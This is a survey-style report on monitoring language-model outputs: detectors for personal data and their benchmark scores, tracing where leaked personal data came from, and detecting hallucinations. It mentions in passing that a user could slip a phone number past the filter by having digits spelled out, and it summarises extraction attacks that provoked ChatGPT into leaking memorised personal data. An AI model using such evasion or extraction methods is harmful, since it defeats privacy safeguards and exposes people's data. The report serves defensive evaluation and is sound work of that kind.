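The operator can add a category without retraining, but the usual design processes the labels again with every text, so longer label descriptions slow down every check. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) offers a variant that encodes the labels once and stores the result. Hsu and Berlin (2026) point out in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* that GLiNER Guard's deployed pipeline still uses rules for phone numbers and tax identifiers. Such mixtures are common, and *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026), which compares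 detectors on personal data that leaks into a model's written reasoning, describes production systems that combine patterns, named-entity models and trained classifiers.

### How Privacy Filter turns tokens into spans

OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free model for finding and masking personal data, in April 2026. It has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only about 50 million for each token, so it can run on a laptop. The unmasked text therefore doesn't have to leave the machine.

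Privacy Filter began as a language model with the same general design as OpenAI's gpt-oss. According to the model card (OpenAI, 2026), the company replaced the layer that predicts the next token with one that labels the current token, and let the model use the words on both sides of that token. Privacy Filter labels a whole text in one pass, without generating any text.

The model's eight categories are people's names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Each category has four tags, for a token that begins a span, lies inside it, ends it, or forms a span alone. One more class covers tokens outside any span, which makes 8 × 4 + 1 = 33 classes. The model gives every token a score for each class.

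A decoder then turns the scores into spans. Choosing the best class for each token separately can produce nonsense, as in this made-up example of a phone number split into three tokens:

| Token | Best phone tag | Score for that tag | Score for "outside" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 123 | begin | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 456 | inside | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 7890 | end | 3.0 | 1.0 |

The highest-scoring labels at each position are "begin", "outside" and "end", which would leave the middle of the number unmarked. The decoder permits only well-formed sequences and picks the one with the highest total score. The sequence "begin, inside, end" totals 7.5 and three "outside" labels total 4.0, so the decoder marks the whole number.

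The total also includes adjustments for moving from one tag to the next, six of which the operator can change. A penalty of 4 for starting a span would lower the total for begin–inside–end to 3.5, and the number would stay visible. Adjustments that discourage spans improve precision, while those that make spans easier to start and continue improve recall but also mask more harmless text.

OpenAI's own example also shows some over-masking. In the email that accompanies its announcement, the filter masks the sender's name, address and phone number, but also a product's launch date. The model card defines the date category as dates that identify a private person, which a launch date doesn't obviously do.

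### OpenAI's scores and stated failures

OpenAI tested Privacy Filter on PII-Masking-300k, a synthetic benchmark in six languages. The model scored an F1 of 96.0% (94.0% precision, 98.0% recall). After OpenAI corrected the benchmark's labels, the F1 rose to 97.4% (96.8% precision, 98.1% recall).

For the correction, the reasoning model GPT-5.4 reviewed spans that Privacy Filter had flagged but the benchmark hadn't labelled. It classified about 10,000 as genuine personal data, and OpenAI stopped counting these as errors. Human reviewers checked 100 and agreed every time. This is good evidence that the benchmark had gaps, but the correction could only raise the score, because nobody looked for personal data that both the benchmark and the filter had missed.

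The model card also reports how much the filter depends on clues. OpenAI wrote simple English examples in which a phrase such as "my home landline number" came before the personal data, came after it, or was absent:

| Position of the clue | Recall, all categories | Recall, phone numbers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 86.3% | 91.9% |
| After | 70.5% | 57.4% |
| None | 58.4% | 31.8% |

This matters for chatbots that display a reply as they generate it. If the monitor must decide whether a number is personal data before the next words arrive, it can't use any clues that follow. Waiting for the complete reply avoids this problem but adds delay. That delay is one reason Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sanitize Your Responses*, monitor the model's activations for privacy leaks during generation.

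The model also misses personal data when the clue that identifies it is far away. In one test, a speaker says that "marigold" will stand for an account number and gives the number much later, and recall falls as the gap grows. OpenAI suspects that the training data had too few such cases, but the architecture may also be responsible. Each layer lets a token draw on at most 128 tokens to either side. If all eight layers have that limit, a clue more than 1,024 tokens away can't affect the label.

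Other failures OpenAI lists include missing names from under-represented regions, masking the names of public organisations, and mistaking harmless random strings for passwords. The filter also struggles with unusual formatting. Recall was 67.4% when the test data spelled out digits as words, and a user who wanted to get a phone number past the filter could ask the chatbot to write it that way. Precision fell to 45.3% when line breaks split the data, partly because the filter mistook fragments of web addresses for people's names.

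### Why other tests give much lower scores

Outside researchers have tested Privacy Filter on a wider range of text. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026) tests the model on 32 datasets in 14 languages. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) introduces a synthetic benchmark with 51 types of personal data in 25 languages and tests five detectors on 1,000 of its records. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (Sadani and Kumar, 2026) uses 100 synthetic documents that OpenAI supplies with Privacy Filter, such as payslips, invoices and tax forms.

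| Test | What counts as correct | Privacy Filter's F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PII-Masking-300k, corrected | Each token | 97.4% |
| PII-Masking-300k, corrected | Each span | 94.2% |
| AI4Privacy | Exact span | 85.5% |
| Payslips, invoices and other forms | Not stated | 58.7% |
| SPY, medical and legal questions | Each token | 54.5% |
| REDACT | Any overlap, right type | 51.2% |
| SPY, medical questions only | Exact span | 46.4% |
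| REDACT | Exact span | 17.1% |

The two REDACT rows come from scoring the same predictions under two matching rules. If the benchmark marks "12 3rd St." and a detector marks "12 3rd", the first rule gives full credit and the second, exact matching, gives none. Such small differences lowered Privacy Filter's score by 34 points and GLiNER's by fewer than 3. Sadani and Kumar noticed that Privacy Filter sometimes includes the space before a word in its span. The extra space doesn't matter for masking text, but exact matching counts the detection as an error, which may explain part of the drop.

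SPY shows how the definition of personal data affects a detector's score. It labels only the data of the person who asked the question, so when Privacy Filter marks the name of that person's doctor, the name counts as a false alarm. In OpenAI's own test on SPY, the filter had a recall of 79.5% but a precision of only 41.4%. After training on a tenth of SPY's training examples, it learned the narrower definition well enough to reach an F1 of 96.2%.

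The forms, by contrast, are hard because they are full of dates, which made up 44.5% of the false alarms, much like the launch date in OpenAI's email. Non-English addresses were the largest group of misses. After masking, 24.9% of the personal values still appeared in full. Sadani and Kumar report a precision of 61.9% and a recall of 62.7%, which would give an F1 of 62.3%. The published F1 is 58.7%, probably because it is an average over documents.

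Uppala reports that the filter "collapses" on Arabic and Cyrillic scripts, with F1 scores of about 4% and 3%, whereas OpenAI measured 87.8% on Arabic and 89.5% on Russian. The scores are hard to compare because the tests differed. Uppala tested Farsi and Ukrainian, and scored only people's names in a general-purpose dataset, where the filter scored only 39.7% even in English. OpenAI used synthetic sentences written to contain many kinds of personal data. Someone who plans to mask Ukrainian support tickets can't rely on either set of scores and would need to label some tickets and test the filter on them.

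Comparisons between detectors on the same data are more informative. Privacy Filter beat Presidio on all six of Uppala's English personal-data tests, by 12 to 42 points. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, did better than Privacy Filter on the medical, legal and financial texts but worse on the others. Uppala also found that XLM-RoBERTa, an older encoder, overtook Privacy Filter after training on about 500 labelled examples of English synthetic data, and about 1,000 of medical data. However, he counted the encoder's spans as correct if they overlapped the labelled ones, while Privacy Filter's had to match exactly, so the encoder may need more examples than this to overtake it.

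On REDACT, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest F1, 63.6%, followed by GPT-4.1 with 59.7%. GLiNER scored 32.0% and Presidio 19.5%. Presidio found only 7% of the most sensitive items, which include health, religion and dates of birth, because few of them have a pattern to match. It found 2% of partial disclosures, such as the last four digits of a Social Security number, compared with 84% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

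Some of the other "misses" on REDACT are masked text such as "[NAME]", which the benchmark counts as an item to detect. That is sensible for studying how a document refers to people, but masked text is not a leak, so a leak monitor should ignore it.

### Relabelling a benchmark

Hsu and Berlin, of Cisco, took the dispute over definitions further in an October 2026 study. They wrote a detailed definition for each of 12 kinds of identifier and had GPT-5 Mini relabel two benchmarks to match. For example, a number counts as a passport number only if the text gives some reason to think it is one, while an email address can count on its format alone.

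Relabelling removed a large share of AI4Privacy's labels. In five categories (card, driving licence, passport, Social Security and tax numbers), 59% to 86% of the positive examples were positive only in the original labels. One of them is "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!", which the benchmark labels as containing a passport number. A word that names the category, such as "passport", appeared in 54.2% of the examples that were positive in both sets of labels, but in only 0.24% of those that were positive only in the original set.

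The new labels are debatable as well. Two other models, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, reviewed a sample of the dropped examples and agreed with 68% and 72% of the removals, respectively. Some of the disputed examples contained numbers in formats that an informed reader would recognise without help, such as that of a Swiss social security number.

On the other benchmark, Nemotron, relabelling mainly marked more text as personal data. The original labels covered each web address as a whole, with no separate label for any IP address (the number that identifies a device on a network) inside it. The NVIDIA version of GLiNER, which was trained on Nemotron, also largely misses these embedded addresses. Hsu and Berlin attribute this to the missing training labels, so fixing it would require changing the labels and retraining the model.

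### Recall at a 0.1% false positive rate

Like the test sets discussed earlier, benchmarks for personal data usually have a far higher share of positives than real traffic. In the Russian benchmark that accompanies *GLiNER Guard*, 79% of the examples include personal data, so a detector's precision on this benchmark is weak evidence of its precision on ordinary messages.

Hsu and Berlin therefore set their thresholds on 100,000 real conversations from WildChat, a collection of chatbot exchanges that users agreed to share. For every detector and category, they chose the lowest threshold that wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of the conversations, then measured recall on the two benchmarks. Their own detector is an encoder with 141 million parameters, trained on 1.12 million relabelled examples. Each cell below gives recall under the new labels, then under the original ones.

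| Benchmark and category | Cisco's detector | NVIDIA GLiNER | Fastino GLiNER2 | Privacy Filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI4Privacy, card | 97.6% / 95.5% | 68.5% / 57.3% | 56.8% / 41.6% | – |
| AI4Privacy, passport | 96.7% / 74.0% | – | 82.5% / 19.7% | – |
| AI4Privacy, Social Security | 92.3% / 23.7% | 49.4% / 12.6% | – | – |
| AI4Privacy, phone | 90.4% / 79.7% | 80.8% / 74.3% | 93.5% / 88.6% | 94.8% / 95.3% |
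| Nemotron, phone | 99.5% / 99.6% | 98.9% / 99.1% | 91.5% / 91.6% | 86.6% / 86.8% |
| Nemotron, IP address | 98.6% / 99.9% | 72.1% / 99.5% | 65.2% / 92.2% | – |

Cisco's detector had the highest recall in 11 of 14 comparisons under the new labels and 9 of 14 under the original ones. The table has dashes for Privacy Filter where its categories are too broad for a fair comparison. It groups card, passport and Social Security numbers as account numbers, and IP addresses with web addresses. Recall for Social Security numbers falls by 69 points when only the labels change.

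The comparison somewhat favours Cisco. GPT-5 Mini labelled the WildChat conversations under Cisco's definitions. A rival detector that flags numbers those definitions exclude therefore needs a stricter threshold, which lowers its recall even in the columns for the original labels. Cisco's own detector doesn't always follow the definitions either. It found 95.5% of the card numbers under the original labels, so it must have flagged more than nine in ten of those that the relabelling had dropped for lack of context.

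The 0.1% limit also applies to each category separately, so with 12 categories, as many as 1.2% of conversations could be falsely flagged. If one conversation in 1,000 contained a card number, about half of the card flags would be wrong, even with a recall of 97.6%.

Cisco's detector takes about 20 milliseconds per text, compared with 174 for Privacy Filter on the same hardware, so it would suit the first stage of a cascade. Its recall varies by language. On three kinds of number for which both sets of labels agreed, it found every English and Dutch example but only 65% of those in Hindi and Telugu.

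### What the text of a span leaves open

Even a perfect span detector couldn't establish that a leak had occurred. A street address might be a private home or a governor's official residence, and the surrounding sentence may not show which. OpenAI's Privacy Filter is meant to mark only information about private people, and an internal version has separate labels for public and private addresses. Cisco's detector also marks organisations' phone numbers and leaves any filtering to the application. This produces more flags, but a company can change its policy without retraining the detector.

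Whether the recipient may see the data depends on records outside the text. In the earlier example of the late parcel, the shop's software can check by comparing the address with the account of the person who is logged in. A related problem is whether a task needs the personal data. Shen (2026), in *PII-Bench*, found that models are adequate at finding personal data but struggle to judge which of it is relevant to the user's request, especially when a text involves several people. A detector also cannot determine from the span whether the model memorised the data or copied it from the prompt.

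A person may also be identifiable when no single detail is sensitive. Suppose a chatbot mentions over several replies that a patient lives in a certain town of 20,000 people, works as a vet and is 41. If one person in 2,000 is a vet, the town has about ten, and probably only one of them is 41. A detector could mark the town, the job and the age, but a filter that masked every such detail would make ordinary conversation useless. In *Early Detection of Re-Identification Risk in Multi-Turn Dialogues*, Lee, Park and Son propose adding up the evidence about each person over a conversation, so that a monitor can flag when the combined details become identifying.

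## Establishing where leaked personal data came from, 2020 to 2026

When a chatbot gives a user a stranger's phone number, the model may have memorised the number from its training text, taken it from the current conversation or another user's session, inferred it from clues in the prompt, or made it up.

### Five sources and the evidence for each

| Source | How the number got into the reply | Evidence that points to this source |
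| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation or retrieved documents | The model copied it from the user's message, the system prompt or a document | The recorded input contains the number |
| Another user's session | A software fault delivered someone else's data | The number is in another session's records but not in this request's input |
| Training text | The model memorised it | The training data contains the number, and the prompt gives too little away for a guess |
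| Inference from clues | The model completed a pattern, such as a company's usual email format | The prompt reveals most of the value, and the model does equally well for people who aren't in the training data |
| Invention | The model generated plausible digits | Nobody has the number, or its owner has no connection with the person named |

A number that a model invents can still do harm, because it may happen to belong to someone. That coincidence also makes it easy to conclude wrongly that the model memorized the number.

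### What the extraction studies recovered

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) showed in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that models memorise personal data. They generated 600,000 samples of text from GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web pages, and looked for passages to which GPT-2 assigned an unusually high probability. One of their tests compared GPT-2 with a file-compression program. A repeated sentence is easy for both to predict, but a stranger's contact details should be hard for both. If GPT-2 predicts those details easily, they were probably in its training data.

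The team picked 1,800 GPT-2 outputs that might be memorised and searched the web for an exact match to each. GPT-2's developers then searched the training data for the same outputs and confirmed 604 different memorised passages. Of these, 46 named people in text other than news, and 32 gave contact details, half of them for private individuals. One passage correctly gave a person's full name, address, email address, phone number and fax number.

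Some outputs mixed memorized details with invented ones. In one, GPT-2 wrote a news article about a real murder in 2013 but named a victim of a 2016 nightclub shooting as the murderer. The accusation is false, even though a search of the training data would find both people.

Carlini and colleagues found that repetition and model size both affected whether GPT-2 reproduced text from its training data. One training document listed certain web addresses many times. The largest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, reproduced every address that appeared at least 33 times, while the smallest reproduced none without extra help.

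Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, checked whether outputs from ChatGPT, a deployed product, were memorised from its training data. They had no access to that data, so they merged four public collections of training text into a nine-terabyte substitute. They counted an output as memorised if it shared at least 50 consecutive tokens with this substitute. In news articles written after the collections were made, they had found no chance overlap longer than 25 tokens, apart from quotations, and they doubled that figure to be safe.

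For $200 in fees, the team recovered more than 10,000 different passages, with personal data about dozens of people. In a sample of 15,000 outputs, 16.9% contained memorised personal data. Of the outputs that appeared to contain personal data, 85.8% had data that the team found in its collection. This check was weaker than the 50-token rule, because a short string such as a common name can match by chance. The team had deliberately provoked these outputs, so the figures don't show how often ChatGPT leaked data in ordinary use.

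A model may have memorised a phone number even if the number doesn't reappear when a team replays the request. When Carlini and colleagues reused the prompts from their most productive method, none of the 273 memorised passages came back reliably. A standard memorisation test on ChatGPT detected only 3.5% of the 1,000 longest passages that Nasr and colleagues had already extracted from it.

### The January 2026 challenge

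Later researchers often tested for memorisation by giving a model the text that came before a phone number or email address in its training data and checking whether the model completed it. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that such tests confuse memory with guessing, because the preceding text often gives the answer away. They measure how much it gives away with

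*c*(*s*, *p*) = LCS(*s*, *p*) / |*s*|,

where *s* is the target, *p* is the prompt, LCS is the length of the longest unbroken string that the two share, and |*s*| is the length of the target. For phone numbers, only digits count.

Suppose the prompt contains the fax number 202-555-0148 and the target is the phone number 202-555-0147. The longest shared string is 202555014, so the overlap is 9/10 = 0.9. A model that copied the fax number and changed the last digit at random would be right one time in nine. It could do better by learning that an office's phone and fax numbers are often consecutive.

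However, the measure can miss clues. If the fax number were 202-556-0147, the prompt would still contain nine of the ten digits in their right places, but the longest unbroken run would be 20255, so the overlap would be only 0.5.

For email addresses, Luo and colleagues score the parts before and after the @ sign separately, leave out endings such as ".com", and average the two scores, weighted by length. Suppose Anna Berg's address is annaberg@gmail.com, and the prompt contains her name and the word "email". Her name contains all eight letters of the first part, and "email" contains four of the five letters of "gmail". The overlap is (8 × 1 + 5 × 0.8)/13, or 0.92, although the prompt does not contain her address.

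The team tested three multilingual models in 32 languages. The models' training data, mC4, is a public web collection, so the team could take real names, email addresses and phone numbers from it. Each prompt was the 100 tokens before the target, and the team counted a hit when the model's output contained the exact address or number.

| Model size (parameters) | Target | Hits | Hit rate | Average overlap, hits | Average overlap, misses |
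| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13 billion | Email | 527 | 1.08% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 13 billion | Phone | 118 | 0.23% | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| 1.3 billion | Email | 364 | 0.75% | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| 1.3 billion | Phone | 91 | 0.19% | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| 560 million | Email | 111 | 0.23% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 560 million | Phone | 17 | 0.03% | 0.89 | 0.18 |

When Luo and colleagues kept only prompts with an overlap below 0.5, hit rates fell to nearly zero in every language. Many of the phone hits came from prompts that contained a fax number or a neighbouring extension. Half of the largest model's phone hits were in French, where the data had many near-duplicate numbers.

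A few hits had low overlap. The largest model produced a Belarusian email address with an overlap of 0, an English phone number with 0.20 and a Swedish one with 0.33. Three cases out of 645 don't change the overall result, but they are the ones an investigator would want to examine for memorisation.

The most persuasive evidence for guessing comes from repeating the test on 16,826 examples whose email addresses weren't in the training data. At each level of overlap, the hit rate was almost the same as before. The models can't have memorised these addresses, so most of the hits on the training data probably didn't need memorisation either.

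Given only a person's name or one other detail, the largest model got 0.06% of email addresses right. About four in five of the correct addresses were at gmail.com, and most of them closely followed the person's name. The model got only 12 phone numbers right, all in Russian, and each was part of the email address in the prompt.

The team also asked the models for lists of email addresses or phone numbers without naming anyone. About 0.3% of the largest model's output was real: 140 email addresses, many of them generic, such as a company's "info" address, and 2,074 phone numbers. The phone numbers are hard to interpret because random digits in a valid format will sometimes match a number in a large web collection.

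Luo and colleagues tried eight statistical tests for whether a text was in the training data, including the comparison with a compression program. The tests mostly had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.60, close to random guessing. Such a test can help find extreme cases among hundreds of thousands of samples, as it did for GPT-2, but still be useless for deciding where one flagged phone number came from.

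### What the earlier evidence still supports

The challenge does not undermine the main finding of the extraction studies. Carlini and colleagues recovered nine random strings, up to 87 characters long, that each appeared in only one training document. A model could not infer such a string from clues in a prompt, so memorization is the only reasonable explanation. The same is true of the long passages and the bitcoin address that Nasr and colleagues extracted from ChatGPT.

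The extraction studies don't justify treating every correct phone number as memorized. A match at high overlap could be memorized or guessed, and the output alone isn't enough to tell which.

The low hit rates also may not generalise. Luo and colleagues tested old models with at most 13 billion parameters, and larger models tend to memorise more. They took only each model's most likely continuation and didn't try to provoke leaks. In their similar test on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model trained partly on emails from the energy company Enron, overlap was closer between hits (0.77) and misses (0.55).

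The study also didn't cover fine-tuning, the further training that companies often do on their own records. This may be the greater risk for a business. In *R.R.*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models. For one dataset used in that training, they recovered about a quarter of the personal details masked in the text available to an attacker.

### Searching the training text

If the prompt contains few clues to the leaked value, the next step is to search the training data for it. *Infini-gram* (2024) presents a search engine that can search a trillion tokens or more. It uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the training text, sorted by the text that begins there. All occurrences of a phrase are therefore next to each other in the list, and the engine finds them by repeatedly halving the range it has to search. For 4.6 trillion tokens, this takes about 42 halvings.

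*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool built on this engine for OLMo, a family of models with public training data. The tool finds the longest stretches of a response that appear word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them. It searches 3.2 billion documents and takes about 4.5 seconds for a response of around 450 tokens.

The tool's display doesn't suit leak investigations very well. To avoid clutter, it keeps only a few stretches of text, chosen for their length and uncommon tokens. It also doesn't allow a full stop in the middle of a stretch, which could split an email address. An investigator would do better to search the index directly for the flagged value in each format it might have.

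A match proves that the text was in the training data, but Liu and colleagues warn that it doesn't prove the document caused the output. The model might have copied the number from the prompt or guessed it. Memorisation is more likely if the prompt had little overlap with the number and the match includes the surrounding words, such as the owner's name and job title.

Finding no match is weaker evidence, since exact search misses altered copies. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) renamed the variables in code snippets and tried to find the originals. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens but fell far behind another method on those longer than 15, because each new name broke up the matching text. Exact search can also miss personal data, such as a phone number that has spaces in the training text but hyphens in the model's output.

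Outsiders can't run this search on most commercial models, because developers keep the training data secret. A collection of public web text is only a partial substitute. When Nasr and colleagues checked 494 of ChatGPT's outputs by hand, they found 150 on the web, but their nine-terabyte collection contained only 70. A match also shows only that the text was public, and the developer may never have trained on it. A company that rents a closed model can ask the developer to search the training data, much as Carlini and colleagues did with OpenAI.

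### Suppressing a memorised value

If a leak appears to come from memorisation, retraining the model without the data takes a lot of compute, so researchers have tried to suppress the parts of the model's internal activity that seem to represent personal data. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at each token. One such method, PrivacyScalpel, reportedly reduced a model's leakage of email addresses from 5.15% to zero.

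Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, tested whether suppression of this kind really targets personal data. They fine-tuned three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on synthetic medical notes that contained names, patient numbers, phone numbers and email addresses. For each type of data, at three depths in each model, they selected the feature whose suppression most reduced the probability of the correct data, which gave 36 cases.

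In each case, the researchers subtracted twice the feature's contribution from the model's activations. For comparison, they also made an equally large change in a random direction. If the random change works as well, the chosen feature has no special connection with personal data, and the intervention may simply be disrupting the model.

Earlier researchers usually judged success by whether the correct data became less probable. By that standard, 17 of the 36 cases succeeded, with the average log-probability falling by at least 0.3. This is a low threshold, because a fall of 0.3 multiplies a probability by about 0.74, so a digit with a 90% chance of appearing would still have a 67% chance.

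The fuller test also required the correct tokens to drop in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, and the effect to be at least five times that of the random change. Only one case passed, a feature for names in the middle of the Llama model. Three passed when the required factor was lowered from five to two. For names in one layer of the Gemma model, the random change reduced the probability more than the chosen feature did in all 50 test examples.

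Suppression could also damage the model. In two of the failed cases, accuracy on medical and general knowledge tests fell by 12 to 34 percentage points. In the one case that passed, accuracy changed by at most one point.

In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues chose candidate features by how often they were active just before the personal data, so that the selection no longer depended on probability. They couldn't distinguish 97.3% of the 150 features they analysed from random directions. Only email addresses showed clear signs of memorisation in all three models, and even that result may partly reflect clues from the patients' names rather than memorisation, since the synthetic addresses were built from those names.

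The method changes activations while the model runs but not its weights, so it doesn't delete anything. Lee and colleagues didn't try to extract the data after suppression, so even the successful case doesn't show that the method would stop a determined attacker. For now, a company that finds memorised data in its own model has better reason to rely on retraining or on an output filter that blocks the value.

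### A leak with no cause in the model

In March 2023, an ordinary software bug let some ChatGPT users see other people's data. According to OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, they could see titles from another active user's chat history, and possibly the first message of a new conversation. The same bug may have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. These included names, email addresses, payment addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, but not full card numbers. OpenAI believes very few people's details reached someone else, because that person had to open a particular account page or a misdirected email to see them.

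ChatGPT's servers kept user information in a cache, a fast temporary store, which they reached through a shared pool of connections. Each connection worked like two queues, with requests going in and answers coming out. If the server cancelled a request after sending it but before receiving the answer, the answer stayed in the connection, and the next request to use that connection could receive it.

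This usually caused an error. But sometimes the leftover data matched the type the server expected, so it looked valid even though it belonged to another user. At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, OpenAI made a server change that accidentally caused many more cancellations and therefore more of these mix-ups.

The bug was in an open-source library that OpenAI used to access the cache, so undoing the server change would have made the leak rarer without fixing the bug. OpenAI helped patch the library and added a check that cached data belongs to the user who requested it. It also searched its logs to confirm that messages were available only to the right users, and combined several data sources to work out whom to notify.

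The exposed data appeared in the list of past chats, on account pages and in emails. A monitor that checked only the model's responses would have missed it, and replaying the affected users' prompts would have shown nothing wrong.

### A procedure for tracing personal data

The checks below start with the records that a company already holds and leave the most expensive search until last.

1. Search the request's own context for the value. This means the user's message, earlier turns, the system prompt, retrieved documents and the results of any tools the model used. Look for other formats too, such as a phone number without spaces. If the value is there, the model most likely copied it, and what remains is to establish whether this user should have had access to that text.

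2. Compare the model's raw output with what the user received. If only the delivered version contains the value, the fault is in the serving software. If both contain it, check whether the software mixed another user's data into the model's input, and search sessions that were active at the same time.

3. Find out whether the value is real and whom it belongs to. If nobody has that phone number, the model invented it and the team should treat the flag as a hallucination. If it belongs to someone with no connection to the person named, coincidence is likely, but a memorised number attached to the wrong name is also possible.

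4. Look for clues in the prompt and calculate the overlap. Then replay the request many times with the clues removed, for example without the fax number. If the value disappears, inference is the likelier explanation, though removing the clues may also have removed the cue that triggered a memory. If it keeps appearing, memorisation becomes much more likely.

5. Search the training data, starting with any records the company used for fine-tuning, since it holds those itself. For a closed model, ask the supplier to search the rest. A long, distinctive match together with low overlap is good evidence of memorisation. If the supplier won't search, a public web page containing the same text makes memorisation plausible, but the team should record the source as unconfirmed.

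## Detecting hallucination: from checking sources to reading activations, 2020 to 2026

Invented phone numbers, dates, court cases and drug doses look just like real ones. The wording of a hallucination provides little evidence that it is false, so a detector needs other evidence. It can compare the response with a document, search the web, run the same question through the model again, or read the model's activations as it generates the response.

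### Agreement with a source, and truth

Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, uses "faithfulness" to mean agreement with a supplied source and "factuality" to mean truth. A summary can be faithful but false, as in the earlier example of the patient's record. If an article about the first Ebola vaccine doesn't name the manufacturer, a summary that adds the correct name, Merck, is true but unfaithful.

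Whether a monitor should flag the true addition depends on the product. A lawyer reading a contract summary will assume that everything in it comes from the contract, so the monitor should flag anything that doesn't. In an ordinary chat there may be no source, so the monitor can only check whether a statement is true.

Cossio also describes a proof that every computable language model will hallucinate on some inputs. The proof constructs a set of correct answers that differs from the model's output on at least one input at every stage of training. In the proof, each input has exactly one correct output, so declining to answer would normally count as a failure too. The result rules out a model that is right about everything, but it does not estimate how often a model will be wrong on questions people actually ask.

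### Checking a response against its source

A source entails a claim if anyone who accepts the source must also accept the claim. A monitor can test for this in three steps:

1. A model splits the response into separate claims.
2. For each claim, a judging model reads the source and decides whether it supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open.
3. The monitor flags every claim that the source doesn't support.

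The first step matters because a sentence can be partly right. If a summary states that a patient takes warfarin and is allergic to penicillin, but the record mentions only the warfarin, a single verdict on the sentence would not show which part is wrong.

The compute needed grows with the number of claims. A summary with 30 claims needs 30 judgements, each of which may involve reading the whole record. A team can save compute by first selecting the passages most relevant to each claim, but if the selection misses the right passage, a supported claim will look unsupported. Faults in retrieving the source, covered in a later section, can also make this check give the wrong result, because a response may agree perfectly with the wrong document.

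Benchmarks of professional work now include source checks. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, describes its version of a legal benchmark, Harvey LAB-AA, in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The benchmark gives AI agents 120 private tasks from 24 areas of legal practice and checks their finished work against each task's documents. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other criterion.

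### Checking a response by searching for evidence

When no source is supplied, a monitor can search for one. FActScore (2023), FacTool (2023) and SAFE (2024) extract the claims from a response, retrieve evidence for each and have a model judge the claim against it. Each claim has to make sense on its own, so "she won it twice" might become "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize twice" before the search.

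Checking every claim against sources is slow. According to Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, one sentence can produce tens of claims, each requiring several searches and model calls. A response of 20 sentences, with ten claims per sentence and three searches per claim, would need 600 searches. That may be acceptable for auditing a sample of responses or for the last stage of a cascade, but it is too slow for a user waiting for an answer.

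Checking claims with web search also produces errors. Obeso and colleagues used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to label training data for a faster detector. To measure how often the labels were wrong, they inserted known errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages and had Claude label 100 of the passages. Claude found 729 of the 904 errors (80.6%), but it also flagged 15.8% of the names, dates and other details left unchanged. At those rates, if one detail in ten were false, only about 36% of the flags would be right.

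A person independently checked 50 labelled spans and agreed with the model on 84% of them. With so few spans, the true agreement rate could be from about 71% to 92%.

Some of the errors come from the labelling rule. The model could label a detail "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information", and the researchers counted the last two as hallucinations. A true fact about an obscure person can therefore count as a hallucination if the web has little information about them.

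### Comparing several answers to the same question

A model's own uncertainty can also be evidence of hallucination, and measuring it requires no source documents. The simplest measure uses the probability that the model assigned to each token it chose. In 2020, Fomicheva and colleagues averaged the logarithms of these probabilities over an output, so that long texts didn't score as more uncertain just because they contained more tokens.

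Token probabilities can mislead because they may reflect uncertainty only about wording. If a model splits its probability between "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris", each version looks doubtful even though all three give the same answer.

SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, compares whole answers instead. The monitor sends the same prompt to the model several more times and checks each sentence of the original answer against the new answers. If the original names a politician's birthplace and the new answers name different towns, the monitor flags the sentence. The method needs only the text of the answers, so it also works on a rented model whose probabilities and activations the customer can't see.

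Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed in the same year, turns disagreement into a number. The monitor samples several answers to a question and groups those with the same meaning. If a share *p*ᵢ of the answers falls into group *i*, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ.

Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened, and the monitor samples ten answers. Six give 1932, in various wordings, three give 1934 and one gives 1930. The entropy is

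*H* = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90.

The unit is the nat because the formula uses natural logarithms. If all ten answers gave the same year, there would be one group with *p* = 1 and the entropy would be 0. If all ten gave different years, the entropy would be ln 10, or 2.30.

Entropy measures how far the answers spread, so it can miss an error that the model makes consistently. Suppose the bridge opened in 1934 but many web pages give 1932, and the model has learned to answer 1932 with a probability of 95%. There is then about a 60% chance that ten samples all give 1932, which would make the entropy 0. Taking more samples would estimate the spread more accurately, but the entropy would still be low. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, make this general objection to methods based on uncertainty.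 SelfCheckGPT has the same weakness, since the extra answers would all repeat the mistake.

The opposite error can occur when a question has several correct answers. If a user asks a model to name a Dickens novel, ten samples might name five different novels, and the entropy would be high even though every answer was correct.

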